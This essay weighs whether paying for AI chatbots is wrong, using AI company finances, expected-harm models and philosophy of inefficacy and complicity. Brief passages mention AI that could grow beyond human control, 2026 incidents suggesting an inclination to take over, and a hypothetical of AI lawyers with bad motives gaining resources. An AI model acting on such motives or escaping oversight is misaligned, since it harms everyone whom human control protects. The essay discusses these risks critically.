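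Demand for one company's product can also help its rivals. Brockman said that OpenAI struggled early in 2026 to gain ground in coding agents, where Anthropic's Claude Code was already prominent, and then concentrated on improving its own. OpenAI might have done this anyway, but a rival's paying customers are good evidence of a market. PitchBook expected Anthropic's profit margins to become the benchmark by which investors price OpenAI. So a customer who picks Anthropic because she trusts it more may also make it slightly easier for OpenAI to raise money.

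There is little evidence that one person's use of AI leads others to use it. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, which means that customers were spending about nine dollars for every dollar they had spent a year earlier. This fits the common pattern in which one team tries a tool and the rest of the company adopts it, but the figure would be the same if the original users had given Claude more work. Long's doubt that his own example mattered probably still applies to most private users, but not to a teacher who requires 200 students to use a particular chatbot or an engineer who chooses the default tool for a large firm.

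### When using AI slows its developer down

Some uses might even hinder a developer. Anthropic told investors that it consistently has more demand than compute, and that it shares its compute across all its work. If the company had a fixed number of chips and always put customers first, heavy use would leave less compute for research, including training new models.

Anthropic's third quarter doesn't fit that picture very well. When demand exceeded its capacity, it bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at considerably higher prices than under its long-term contracts. This was one of the main reasons for its operating loss. The extra customers cost Anthropic money, but they also led it to rent more chips, which may otherwise have gone to another company's training run. Nobody outside the industry can say whether the total amount of AI research went up or down.

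Free use costs the developer money. Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access in half a year, about 7 per cent of its compute costs. A subscriber who runs agents all day on a fixed monthly plan may also cost more to serve than she pays. But running up these costs would be a poor way to sabotage a developer, because the extra use adds to the demand that the company shows investors, may produce useful data and, over a year or two, encourages the company to order more chips. The typical paying customer, however, is profitable. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

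Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the more hopeful idea that a company with plenty of revenue from its current model will see less need to rush out the next one. While its revenue grew about twelvefold from the year before, its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion to about $314 billion.

### A model of what a subscription costs the world

One Claude subscriber who believed that AI might kill everyone tried to put a price on all this, using figures from 2025. He wanted to know how much a person would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm done by a subscription. (Whether cancelling a harm makes it acceptable to cause it is a separate question.) The model has four inputs:

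1. Each dollar of revenue adds about $7 to the company's valuation, a typical multiple for a startup.
2. The company raises and spends 5 to 20 per cent of its valuation.
3. Frontier developers will spend $66 billion in total in 2026.
4. Cancelling all the harm they do would cost between 10 and 100 times what the world spends on AI safety, which he put at $30 million to $100 million a year.

The first two inputs give the extra spending that a dollar causes. Dividing by the third gives its share of all frontier spending, and multiplying by the fourth gives the donation. If the company raises 10 per cent of its valuation and cancelling all the harm costs $2 billion, the donation for each dollar of subscription is

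7 × 0.10 × $2 billion / $66 billion ≈ $0.02

The full model replaces these single values with ranges. Its median estimate was a donation of $0.06 per dollar spent, and its mean was $0.87. For a $20 monthly subscription, the donation would be a little over $1 a month using the median, or about $17 using the mean.

The mean is the right figure for expected harm, but here it depends almost entirely on unlikely combinations of inputs. With a multiple of 7, even taking the top of every stated range gives only $0.21. An average of $0.87 requires cases in which revenue adds far more to a company's valuation, or safety costs far more than $10 billion. Such cases may be possible, but anyone who relies on the mean needs to explain why they are likely enough to matter.

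The figure of $66 billion contains a simpler mistake. It is based on the assumptions that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised $63 billion in 2025, that this would last 18 months, and that the three account for half of the industry's spending. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year. Actual spending is higher. The Information reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion this year. OpenAI is also burning $45 billion of cash, so it alone is spending roughly $80 billion.

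The multiple of 7 can overstate how much each dollar adds to the company's valuation, because investors apply it to *annual* revenue. A $240 annual subscription adds 7 × $240 = $1,680 to the valuation once, not every year. If the subscriber stays for five years, she pays $1,200, so each dollar adds $1.40 instead of $7. The company might raise money several times based on that valuation, which would increase the effect. The model also leaves out the most direct way she contributes, which is that the company spends her money on research.

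We can redo the first two steps with figures from Anthropic's listing. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, or 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It raised about $105 billion in new money, which is 7 per cent of that. If two-thirds of the new money goes to research, as two-thirds of its compute did, each dollar of annual revenue leads to

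22 × 0.07 × 0.66 ≈ $1.02

of research. This can't be right as an estimate of pass-through. It is almost three times the 36 cents that Anthropic spent on research compute and internal use per dollar of revenue, with money from every source. The mistake is to treat the average multiple as if it applied to each additional dollar. Investors pay 22 times revenue because they expect Anthropic to grow enormously, and one more subscriber barely changes that expectation.

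The 36-cent figure seems a better starting point. If Anthropic's research budget grew in line with its revenue, pass-through would be about 36 cents, excluding researchers' salaries. If the argument about shareholders were entirely right, it would be zero. Anthropic has enough cash to ignore small changes in revenue for now, but its long-term orders depend on demand, so pass-through is probably somewhere in between. Ten cents is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. Using 10 cents in the model instead of 70 cuts the donation in the example from 2 cents per dollar to 0.3 cents.

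The figure could be considerably higher for OpenAI. If OpenAI kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, fees and marketing, as Anthropic did, and spent all of it on research because investors wouldn't provide more, pass-through would be 66 cents. That is close to an upper limit, because OpenAI has many free users to serve and would probably spend some of the money on other things.

### From capability to danger

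None of this matters morally unless more capable AI is dangerous. According to Mint's account of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that AI could develop beyond what "humans [can] understand and control" and that a catastrophe might cause more harm than any insurer would cover. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so we can't infer from a warning in a prospectus how likely they think the risk is. They also have a commercial reason to sound calm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the industry for years, thinks the commercial motive was stronger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

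Amodei was more direct in his September essay, quoted by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. He argued that slowing down by even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and using the time to make them safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

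Money spent on research now also raises a specific worry. In its November amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically speeds up its progress. In the original filing, it had warned that its models might then improve faster than its safety measures. If so, an extra dollar of compute could buy more progress next year than it did last year, with less time to check the results.

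People disagree widely about the probability of disaster. Häggström's double-digit estimate and the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which covered a wider range of disasters, both suggest that it is high. Skeptics can point out that a system may be very good at writing software without being able or inclined to take over the world, and that current methods may stop improving before they produce one that could. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt the point about inclination, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could defeat every attempt to stop it.

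The share price is poor evidence about extinction. Investors seem to side with the doubters, since they paid $83 a share for profits that mostly lie in the 2030s, but even a pessimist has little reason to bet on extinction, because an investor who won that bet could not spend the winnings.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. With a pass-through of 10 cents per dollar, a $240 annual subscription adds $24 a year to research. If $200 billion buys the industry one year of progress, that $24 brings every later model forward by 24 / 200,000,000,000 of a year, or about four thousandths of a second. If having a year less to prepare raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which is a cautious reading of what Amodei wrote, losing a year means 80 million expected deaths. The subscriber's share is about 0.01 expected deaths for each year she subscribes.

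Someone who thinks a lost year raises the chance of extinction by only one in a million would estimate 0.000001 deaths from the same subscription. Paying OpenAI instead, at the highest plausible pass-through, would multiply either estimate by less than seven, whereas the two views of the danger differ by a factor of 10,000.

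## Whether a contribution too small to notice can be wrong

A Claude subscription came out above at somewhere between 0.01 and 0.000001 expected deaths a year, depending on how dangerous one thinks faster AI development is. Many subscribers would say that the true figure is zero, because no company changes its plans over one customer. This is the *inefficacy objection*. For one person among the hundreds of millions who use chatbots, it goes as follows:

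1. The harm that an AI company may cause makes it wrong to pay the company only if the harm would be smaller or less likely without the payment.
2. A company with hundreds of millions of users will build the same models at the same time whether or not one of them pays.
3. So the danger is the same whether or not she subscribes.
4. So the danger doesn't make it wrong for her to subscribe.

Every other subscriber can say the same. If they all stopped paying, the company would have much less to spend, so the argument seems to excuse each of them for something they do together. Some philosophers reject premise 1 and others reject premise 2.

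### Bandits and torturers

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village of a hundred people. On the first raid each bandit eats one villager's lunch, so each clearly harms somebody. The following week the bandits have moral doubts. Every villager has a bowl of a hundred beans, and nobody would notice having one bean fewer, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can claim that he hasn't noticeably harmed anyone.

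Glover wanted to show that a harm doesn't count as zero just because it is too small to notice. He thought that if it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm. In his example, each bandit still eats a hundred beans that belong to other people.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made the case harder by replacing beans with pain. A thousand torturers each used to work on one victim, turning up the current a thousand times until he was in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current once for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as they did before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers obviously act wrongly. One of his explanations is that effects nobody can perceive may still matter morally. (Another is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set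 of acts that together do harm, even if it has no bad effect of its own.)

It is hard to see how a pain could exist if nobody feels it, although a bean can be lost without anyone missing it. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the torturers' case is impossible. He considers one victim and a thousand switches. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on, and says he is when all of them are on. If no single switch changed how he felt, he would have to give the same answer after each switch as he gave before it, and would still deny being in pain after the thousandth. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

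This argument seems a little hasty, because "in pain" is a vague description and a man might change his answer without feeling any different. But the puzzle about unfelt pain matters less for AI than for torture. If a subscriber's money has any effect, it slightly changes the probability that all eight billion people die, rather than harming each of them slightly. A change in probability can matter even though nobody feels it.

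### Kagan's butcher

Most real cases, according to Kagan, work through triggers. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. He doesn't care whether he has sold 7 or 13, but after 25 sales he orders another crate, and a farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is

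(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

If a butcher orders a crate of *T* chickens after every *T* purchases, each purchase has a 1/*T* chance of triggering the killing of *T* more chickens. The expected harm of a purchase is (1/*T*) × *T*, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken from the farm after every sale. The expected effect of one purchase therefore equals the average effect of all of them. The customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because the result is the same for any *T*.

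It doesn't matter who buys the 25th chicken. If the day's sales come to exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second order by staying at home. If they come to 67, no single customer could have, since the butcher would have ordered two crates anyway. A customer needs to estimate the chance that the day's total will be an exact multiple of 25, and without special information that is again 1 in 25.

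Kagan allows an exception for people who have special information. Suppose a reliable caller tells you that 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Your purchase won't affect any chickens, and Kagan accepts that someone who judges acts purely by their results would not object to it unless it encouraged others.

On this view, accepting premise 2 of the inefficacy objection means mistaking a high probability for a certainty. The company will almost certainly build the same models without one subscriber, but even a small chance that one subscription makes a difference matters when the possible harm is large enough.

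### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that real shoppers are more like the customer who got the phone call. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. The 18,001st sale in a month would lead him to print 25,000 the next month, 5,000 more than usual. A buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase for the expected effect of buying a shirt to be one extra shirt. Anyone who knows Richard's sales history knows that the chance is far lower, so the expected effect is close to zero.

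Budolfson thinks that many markets have enough slack to work like this. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat left over. Ranchers who lease public land tend to raise as many cattle as their grazing permits allow, so a tiny change in the price of beef has little effect on the size of the herd. When one household switches off its lights, the change is too small for the power station to measure. He argues that in all these cases the expected effect of one person's choice is closer to zero than to the average effect.

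He is right that 1/*T* is an estimate, and that better information can overturn it. It is less clear that slack explains how an individual could be powerless when the group is not. Under the rule Budolfson describes, Richard would go on printing 20,000 T-shirts a month even if all 15,000 of his customers gave them up. Richard Yetter Chappell argues more generally in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) that the strongest arguments for saying one person shouldn't bother are equally good arguments for saying the group shouldn't. Alastair Norcross, who defended the same sort of calculation as Kagan, also argues that objections based on the complexity of supply chains fail.

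Suppose, more realistically, that Richard would stop printing if nobody bought anything. Some sale between the first and the 15,000th must then make a difference, and a customer near that point has far more than the average effect. The effects of the individual sales must add up to the effect of all the sales together. So if slack makes a purchase matter less than average at one level of sales, purchases must matter more than average at another. Someone who doesn't know the current level of sales has no reason to assume it is one where their purchase matters less.

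### Large contracts and rounded figures

AI companies buy compute in contracts worth billions of dollars, but one customer can still have an expected effect on how much they buy. Suppose a company spends 10 cents of each extra dollar of revenue on research compute, which it buys in blocks of $1 billion. It buys another block for every $10 billion of extra revenue, which is about 42 million annual subscriptions at $240. By Kagan's reasoning, one subscription has a 1 in 42 million chance of triggering a $1 billion purchase. The expected effect is about $24, the same as if the company bought its chips one at a time.

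The growth figures investors see work the same way. If a company reports its revenue to the nearest $100 million, an extra $240 will almost certainly leave the published figure unchanged. But there is about a 1 in 420,000 chance that it raises the figure by $100 million, so on average it still adds $240 to what investors see. Investors may not respond in proportion, though. Narrowly missing a forecast could hurt the share price badly, while a similar change in an ordinary quarter might have no effect.

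Budolfson's objection would succeed here only if somebody knew that the company was a long way from its next order. Richard's sales vary by 2,000 shirts, and his trigger lies well outside that range. AI revenue is much harder to predict. PitchBook's range for Anthropic's revenue in 2030 is more than $100 billion wide, and with a trigger every $10 billion it would contain about ten triggers. When the range of possible outcomes contains so many triggers, 1/*T* is a reasonable estimate.

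Other kinds of slack are more relevant to AI. Anthropic has enough in reserve to keep spending for a while if customers leave. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, the chips that one developer doesn't buy may go to another, much as the number of grazing permits fixes the number of cattle. But slack of this kind would weaken the effect of a million cancellations in the same proportion as the effect of one. It is therefore a reason to use a low pass-through, or to think that the danger doesn't depend much on what one company spends, but not to think that a single subscriber counts for less than her share.

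### Helping without making a difference

Some philosophers reject premise 1 instead. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, agrees with Budolfson that an act's chance of making a difference is sometimes zero, or so small that we can treat it as zero, but she denies that such an act is useless. Voters in a large election often think that their vote helps to elect their candidate, although they don't expect the result to depend on it. Nefsky thinks they are right, because an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

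Not every contribution helps. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, gives the example of two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4. One passer-by has a $5 bill, a second has a $10 bill, and a third has a quarter. Together, the first two can buy the hikers three bars. Adding the quarter would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys three bars, so the third passer-by has no reason to put it in.

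She contrasts this with a case of Parfit's. Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand people at its edge have a pint of water each. These people can pour their water into a cart that will carry it to the men, who will share it equally. One pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to notice. Nefsky thinks a pint could still help, because the outcome is open and depends on how many people give. If a perfectly reliable machine were going to fill the cart anyway, the outcome would be closed, and another pint would be as useless as the quarter.

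A subscription seems more like a pint than a quarter, since millions of similar payments add up to something a company can spend. It can help to bring about a catastrophe, in Nefsky's sense, only if the outcome is still open. A subscriber's payment adds nothing if the industry would build the dangerous system anyway, on the same date and with the same precautions. But if the outcome still depends partly on how much money the industry gets, her payment may help to bring it about, even if we can't describe any event that would have gone differently without it.

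James Fanciullo's reply, *What Is the Point of Helping?*, raises an obvious worry. If the men in the desert would suffer exactly as much without my pint, it is hard to see why I should give it up. Nefsky can answer that if everyone waits until their own pint would be decisive, no one will ever give any water. That explains why it would be good if people in general gave their water, but it doesn't obviously give each of them a reason to do so.

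Nefsky's account is also hard to use for comparing reasons. If paying for a chatbot helps to create a danger, then a year's subscription and a company's $100,000 contract both help, and we need to know roughly how much each contributes before we can weigh it against the benefits. Her view of our obligations is therefore fairly lenient. She argues that we have an *imperfect* duty in such cases, meaning that we must act in the helpful way often enough but not on every occasion. She thinks one drive on a sunny Sunday isn't wrong, though a person who never drives less may be failing in a duty. By the same reasoning, someone worried about AI should sometimes refuse to pay for AI services but wouldn't have to refuse every one.

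For AI, expected harm seems the better guide wherever we can estimate it. Nefsky's view matters most to someone who is convinced that their chance of making a difference is zero. Large contracts and rounded accounts don't give us a good reason to believe that.

### A sum for one subscription

We can put the size of the industry and the size of the danger into one formula:

Expected deaths = *N* × *P* × *e* × (*s* / *S*)

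Every input is an assumption:

- *N*, the number of people a catastrophe would kill: 8 billion, which assumes that it kills everyone.
- *P*, the chance of such a catastrophe: 10 per cent, near the level of the more worried estimates reported above.
- *s*, what the subscriber adds to the industry's spending: $240 a year, which assumes that the company spends all of it on building AI.
- *S*, the industry's total yearly spending: $66 billion.
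- *e*, the responsiveness of the risk to spending: unknown. If the industry spent 1 per cent more for a year, the chance of catastrophe would rise by *e* per cent of its present value. With *e* at 1, it would go from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent.

The result is

8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × *e* × (240 / 66,000,000,000) ≈ 2.9 × *e*

Anyone who leaves out *e* is assuming it is 1. In *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, Gesang discusses a similar calculation for climate change, which divides one person's emissions by total emissions and multiplies the result by the total harm. He objects that this isn't an expected-utility calculation, because it ignores how likely the effects are. Kagan has a related objection to dividing up responsibility. If five people save 25 lives when four people would have been enough, each person's share is five lives, but no single person made a difference. Likewise, a share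 of the spending isn't the same as a change in the risk, and *e* converts one into the other.

The table shows expected deaths per year of subscribing for different values of *e* and *S*, including larger values of *S* because $66 billion is almost certainly too low.

| *e* | *S* = $66 billion | *S* = $200 billion | *S* = $660 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.096 | 0.029 |
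| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.0096 | 0.0029 |
| 0.001 | 0.0029 | 0.00096 | 0.00029 |

With a pass-through of 10 cents per dollar, every figure in the table would be ten times smaller.

The subscriber provides only 3.6 billionths of $66 billion. But a 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, and 3.6 billionths of that is nearly three deaths. So a tiny share of a vast harm is not necessarily a small harm. The subscriber's contribution to the harm may still be small if *e* is low enough, but we can't tell that from the size of the share.

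Nobody has measured *e*. If a year's spending produces a year of progress, then 1 per cent less spending delays progress by about four days. For *e* to be 1, four extra days would have to remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and an extra year would have to remove all 10 points. That seems far too optimistic about what people would do with a year. On the cautious reading of Dario Amodei's essay used above, losing a year adds one percentage point to the risk, so *e* is 0.1. With $200 billion of spending and a pass-through of 10 cents, that gives the earlier estimate of about 0.01 deaths. If a lost year adds only one in a million to the risk, *e* is 0.00001.

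Money might also bring a catastrophe forward without making it more likely. In that case *e* is zero, and the subscriber makes deaths happen sooner but causes no extra ones. At $66 billion for a year of progress, $240 brings the date forward by about a ninth of a second. A 10 per cent chance that 8 billion people each lose a ninth of a second is an expected loss of 2.9 years of life. If a typical victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is equivalent to about 0.07 deaths. The money would also bring forward any good that AI does in the other 90 per cent of cases, which could easily be worth more.

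The value of *e* could even be negative for payments to a company that uses them to make the whole industry safer. The formula allows this but provides no evidence that it happens.

### Does the sum prove too much?

A critic might say that a method like this implies that many ordinary purchases are wrong. A teenager who buys a graphics card for games gives money to a company that supplies AI developers with chips, and someone who buys a phone from Google pays a frontier developer. If the calculation implies that those purchases are wrong, perhaps we should distrust it.

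But the calculation estimates only one expected harm, which isn't enough to show that a purchase is wrong, because people accept small expected harms to others all the time. On American roads a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so driving 10,000 miles a year leads to roughly 0.0001 expected deaths, including the driver's own. With a pass-through of 10 cents and $200 billion of spending, a Claude subscription reaches the same level when *e* is about 0.001. If *e* is lower than that, subscribing is less dangerous than ordinary driving, and buying the phone or the graphics card probably is too. If *e* is 0.1, subscribing is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving, and we should worry about some of the other purchases as well. That would be unwelcome, but it wouldn't show that the calculation was mistaken. The critic is right, though, that somebody who gives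 up a chatbot because of this calculation should apply it to her other purchases.

A second criticism is that nobody should base decisions on probabilities of a few in a billion. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, replied to two essays with a similar argument about voting. On one estimate, a voter in an American presidential election had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. Parfit calculated the expected benefit of voting by multiplying that chance by the number of Americans and by what the better candidate's victory would be worth to each of them. If 340 million people would each gain the equivalent of $10, the expected benefit is $34, a decent return on half an hour spent voting. Even a tiny chance should therefore count when the outcome affects so many people.

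Parfit's reply works well for the ratio *s*/*S*, which is tiny because the industry is huge, and which we know to within a factor of ten or so. *P* and *e* are unreliable, and neither has to be tiny. The reply works less well for *e*, because we can estimate the chance of a tie from many past elections, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate how money affects the risk.

Not knowing *e* is no reason to set it at zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that *e* is 0.001 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.1. Her average is 0.0109, about eleven times the value she thinks most likely, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility she considers unlikely. If she changes that 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the average falls to about 0.002. The calculation therefore shows that a subscription might matter, and roughly what she would have to believe for it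 to matter a lot, but not whether it does.

### The cheap AI lawyer

Katja Grace describes a more extreme choice in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). A client who needs legal help can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that such AI systems have bad motives and that humanity is gradually losing control as people hand them more resources. She cares about this, but her own case would contribute very little to the problem, and she isn't willing to pay $9,900 more to avoid contributing.

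Suppose a million people face the same choice, and that if they all hire the AI lawyer, they raise the chance of everyone's death by one in 1,000. Each use then adds one in a billion. If each person values her own life at $10 million, the risk she adds to herself is equivalent to losing one cent, and she saves $9,900, so she hires the AI lawyer. If they all do so, each faces an added one in 1,000 chance of death, which is equivalent to losing $10,000. Each is then $100 worse off than if they had all hired human lawyers, and the rest of humanity faces the same added risk without saving anything.

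Nobody in this story has miscalculated her own interests, but each choice imposes a one-in-a-billion risk of death on each of eight billion people. That comes to eight expected deaths, which saving $9,900 doesn't justify. According to the inefficacy objection, nobody has done anything wrong because each contribution is so small. But a chooser's contribution is small, and her choice reasonable, only if she ignores the risk to everyone else.

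AI Impacts adds that people have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to use the dangerous systems anyway. Someone who would never deploy such a system if the decision were hers alone may deploy one once she believes enough others will. If she is right, the outcome is closed in Nefsky's sense and her restraint would save nobody. But if a million people believe this, it may be true only because they believe it. Each of them would have good reason to support a rule that stopped everyone, including herself, from hiring the AI lawyer.

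A person deciding about a $20 subscription usually has much less than $9,900 at stake, so the cost of abstaining is a weaker excuse for her. She also has much weaker grounds for thinking that her choice adds one in a billion to the risk of extinction. Her choice would add that much only if *e* were about 80, assuming a pass-through of 10 cents and $200 billion of industry spending.

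## Taking part in a wrong without making a difference

In *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, Adam Zerner explained his disdain for chatbots with the example of a man who killed your family, got away with it, and now runs the best restaurant in town. Eating there would have no bad consequences, but Zerner thought most people would still refuse. Their refusal suggests that we can have a reason to avoid dealing with someone even when it makes no difference, and the inefficacy objection doesn't apply to such a reason. The refusal doesn't prove that eating there is wrong, though, since people also refuse things out of grief or disgust.

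Thomas Kwa thought the comparison fails because OpenAI developed ChatGPT out of recklessness, not malice. Someone replied that most people would also avoid the restaurant if the owner had killed the family recklessly. That seems right, since few parents would eat at a restaurant owned by the drunk driver who killed their child.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the murder has already happened, so no diner can contribute to it. Much of the reason to stay away is probably loyalty to the dead, which a stranger passing through town wouldn't share. People who fear AI are worried about a harm that hasn't happened yet and that their money might help pay for. A closer comparison would be a restaurant whose delivery drivers race past a primary school. They haven't hit anyone yet, the owner means no harm, and one more order doesn't make them drive any faster. A customer who knows about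 the driving still has some reason to order elsewhere, because she would be paying for it.

### What complicity is

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to another person's wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are each fully responsible for it, which makes them more than accomplices. Someone who contributes nothing to the wrong, such as a person who pardons it when it is wholly in the past, is less than an accomplice.

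A burglary shows how complicity differs from its neighbours. The burglar causes the loss. A friend who knowingly lends him a crowbar is complicit. A shopkeeper who sold him the crowbar without suspecting anything enabled the burglary but isn't complicit, because he couldn't reasonably have known. A neighbour who later buys the stolen television benefits from the burglary, and another who thinks the victim deserved it endorses it. Both may be acting badly, but neither helped the burglar get in. (If he broke in because he knew the neighbour would buy the television, she did contribute.)

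Someone who eats at a murderer's restaurant benefits from his cooking and may seem to condone the murder, but she isn't complicit in it. Buying meat is a harder case because, although the chicken in the shop is already dead, the money helps pay for the next one. Martin (2014), in *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming*, notes that many people become vegetarians because they think eating factory-farmed meat makes them complicit in how farms produce it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether a single purchase always contributes to a company's wrong. Paying for an AI subscription is more like buying the chicken than eating at the restaurant, so Katz's question applies to it too.

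### Joining the developer's project

A woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to write an email to her landlord. She has read about the dangers of AI and would be happy if the company never trained a more capable model.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains his idea of a *participatory intention*, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If you buy the cheese and I buy the wine for our picnic, we each have this intention, and the picnic explains why we both went to the shop.

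By contrast, the woman writes her email because she wants her landlord to fix the boiler, and her use of the chatbot makes sense without reference to the company's plans. On Kutz's principle, she doesn't seem to be complicit. Somebody who pays the same $20 because he wants OpenAI to build superintelligence first would be complicit if building it is wrong.

Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, thinks Kutz's principle is too narrow. He holds that people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they *knowingly* participate in it, even if they contribute nothing to it. Criminal law is similarly divided over accomplices. According to Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, British law required only that an accomplice know his act would tend to help the crime, while the dominant American rule required that he act with the purpose of helping it. The woman with the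 email knows that her act would tend to help, but helping is not her purpose.

Lawson's principle could therefore include her, but only if paying a company counts as participating in what it does. If so, anyone who knowingly buys a Google phone also participates in Google's AI research. Kutz's narrower principle seems better for ordinary customers, although it too easily excuses people who help a great deal but want something else. For example, a man who sells a gun to someone he knows plans to commit murder with it isn't excused because he only wanted the money.

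### Whether the money has to help

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, avoids that problem by requiring a causal contribution. On his view, accomplices make a difference to the world through what somebody else does, even if the wrong might have happened without them. If a burglar used his friend's crowbar, the friend helped with that burglary, even if the burglar would otherwise have broken a window to get in.

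Gardner compares this to the arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner accepts that the total number of sales may be the same either way. But the dealer still has to answer for his own sales. He could justify them by pointing to other people's sales only if he sold arms *in order to* prevent those sales, which he doesn't.

Kutz disagrees with Gardner about causation and thinks a potential contribution is enough for complicity. He gives the example of someone who supplies a burglar with a second set of tools in case the first breaks. If the burglar never uses the spare tools, Gardner would call this a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. Kutz would still treat the supplier as an accomplice.

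Whether a subscription is like the crowbar or the spare tools depends on the developer's finances. If the company spends part of the woman's money on research, her payment is like the crowbar. If the argument about shareholders is entirely right and her payment only saves them from selling a few shares, it is at most like the spare tools. In that case neither philosopher would call her complicit, because she has contributed nothing and does not intend to join in.

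The shareholder argument is probably not entirely right, so Gardner would say that the subscriber has something to justify. She can't justify subscribing by saying that the company would build the same model anyway, because she isn't subscribing to prevent anything worse. But she can point to what the chatbot does for her, and Gardner would consider that before deciding whether to call her an accomplice.

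### How serious the complicity is

Even if the woman is complicit, it matters a great deal how complicit she is. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that some ways of being mixed up in a wrong are worse than others. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, gives their measure of blame as

Blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is responsibility, which depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew she was contributing to a wrong. *B* is how bad the wrong is. *C* is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether she could reverse it and whether she helped with the planning. *S* is how much she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but has an *R* of zero, so he bears no blame.

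For the woman with the email, *R* is fairly high because nobody forces her to subscribe and she knows about the danger. *S* is zero. If the wrong is endangering everyone, *B* is about as large as it could be, but *C* is tiny on almost every measure. Her blame therefore depends on multiplying a very large number by a very small one, which also made expected deaths hard to estimate. The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody can measure these factors precisely and because, in its second half, sharing a murderer's purpose oddly adds no more blame than sharing a shoplifter's.

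Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. Aid workers may have to let a warlord take some of their supplies to feed people who would otherwise starve. They are still contributing to a wrong, despite their good intentions, but refusing would be worse. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that contributing as an accomplice is always blameworthy. A review of the book points out that people deciding what to do want to know whether an act would be justified, not merely whether they would have an excuse. In those terms, complicity gives the subscriber a reason to cancel, which the chatbot's benefits might outweigh.

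Catholic moral theology has long distinguished *formal cooperation*, in which a person shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, from *material cooperation*, in which he helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation is also wrong if the helper carries out part of the wrongful act himself, but otherwise a good enough reason can justify it. The reason must be stronger when the wrong is more serious or the help is closer to it. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman commits no mortal sin if he does it for fear of serious harm to himself.

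The woman with the email cooperates materially and very remotely, so an ordinary reason might be enough. The Vatican's doctrinal office reasoned similarly in December 2020, when it allowed Catholics to take Covid-19 vaccines produced or tested with cells descended from fetuses aborted decades earlier, calling the cooperation remote. But those abortions had already happened, whereas a subscriber pays before the harm she fears. Her reason should probably be somewhat better than convenience, at least if she thinks the danger is great.

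### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which refusing to take part would make things worse. George is a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research harder.

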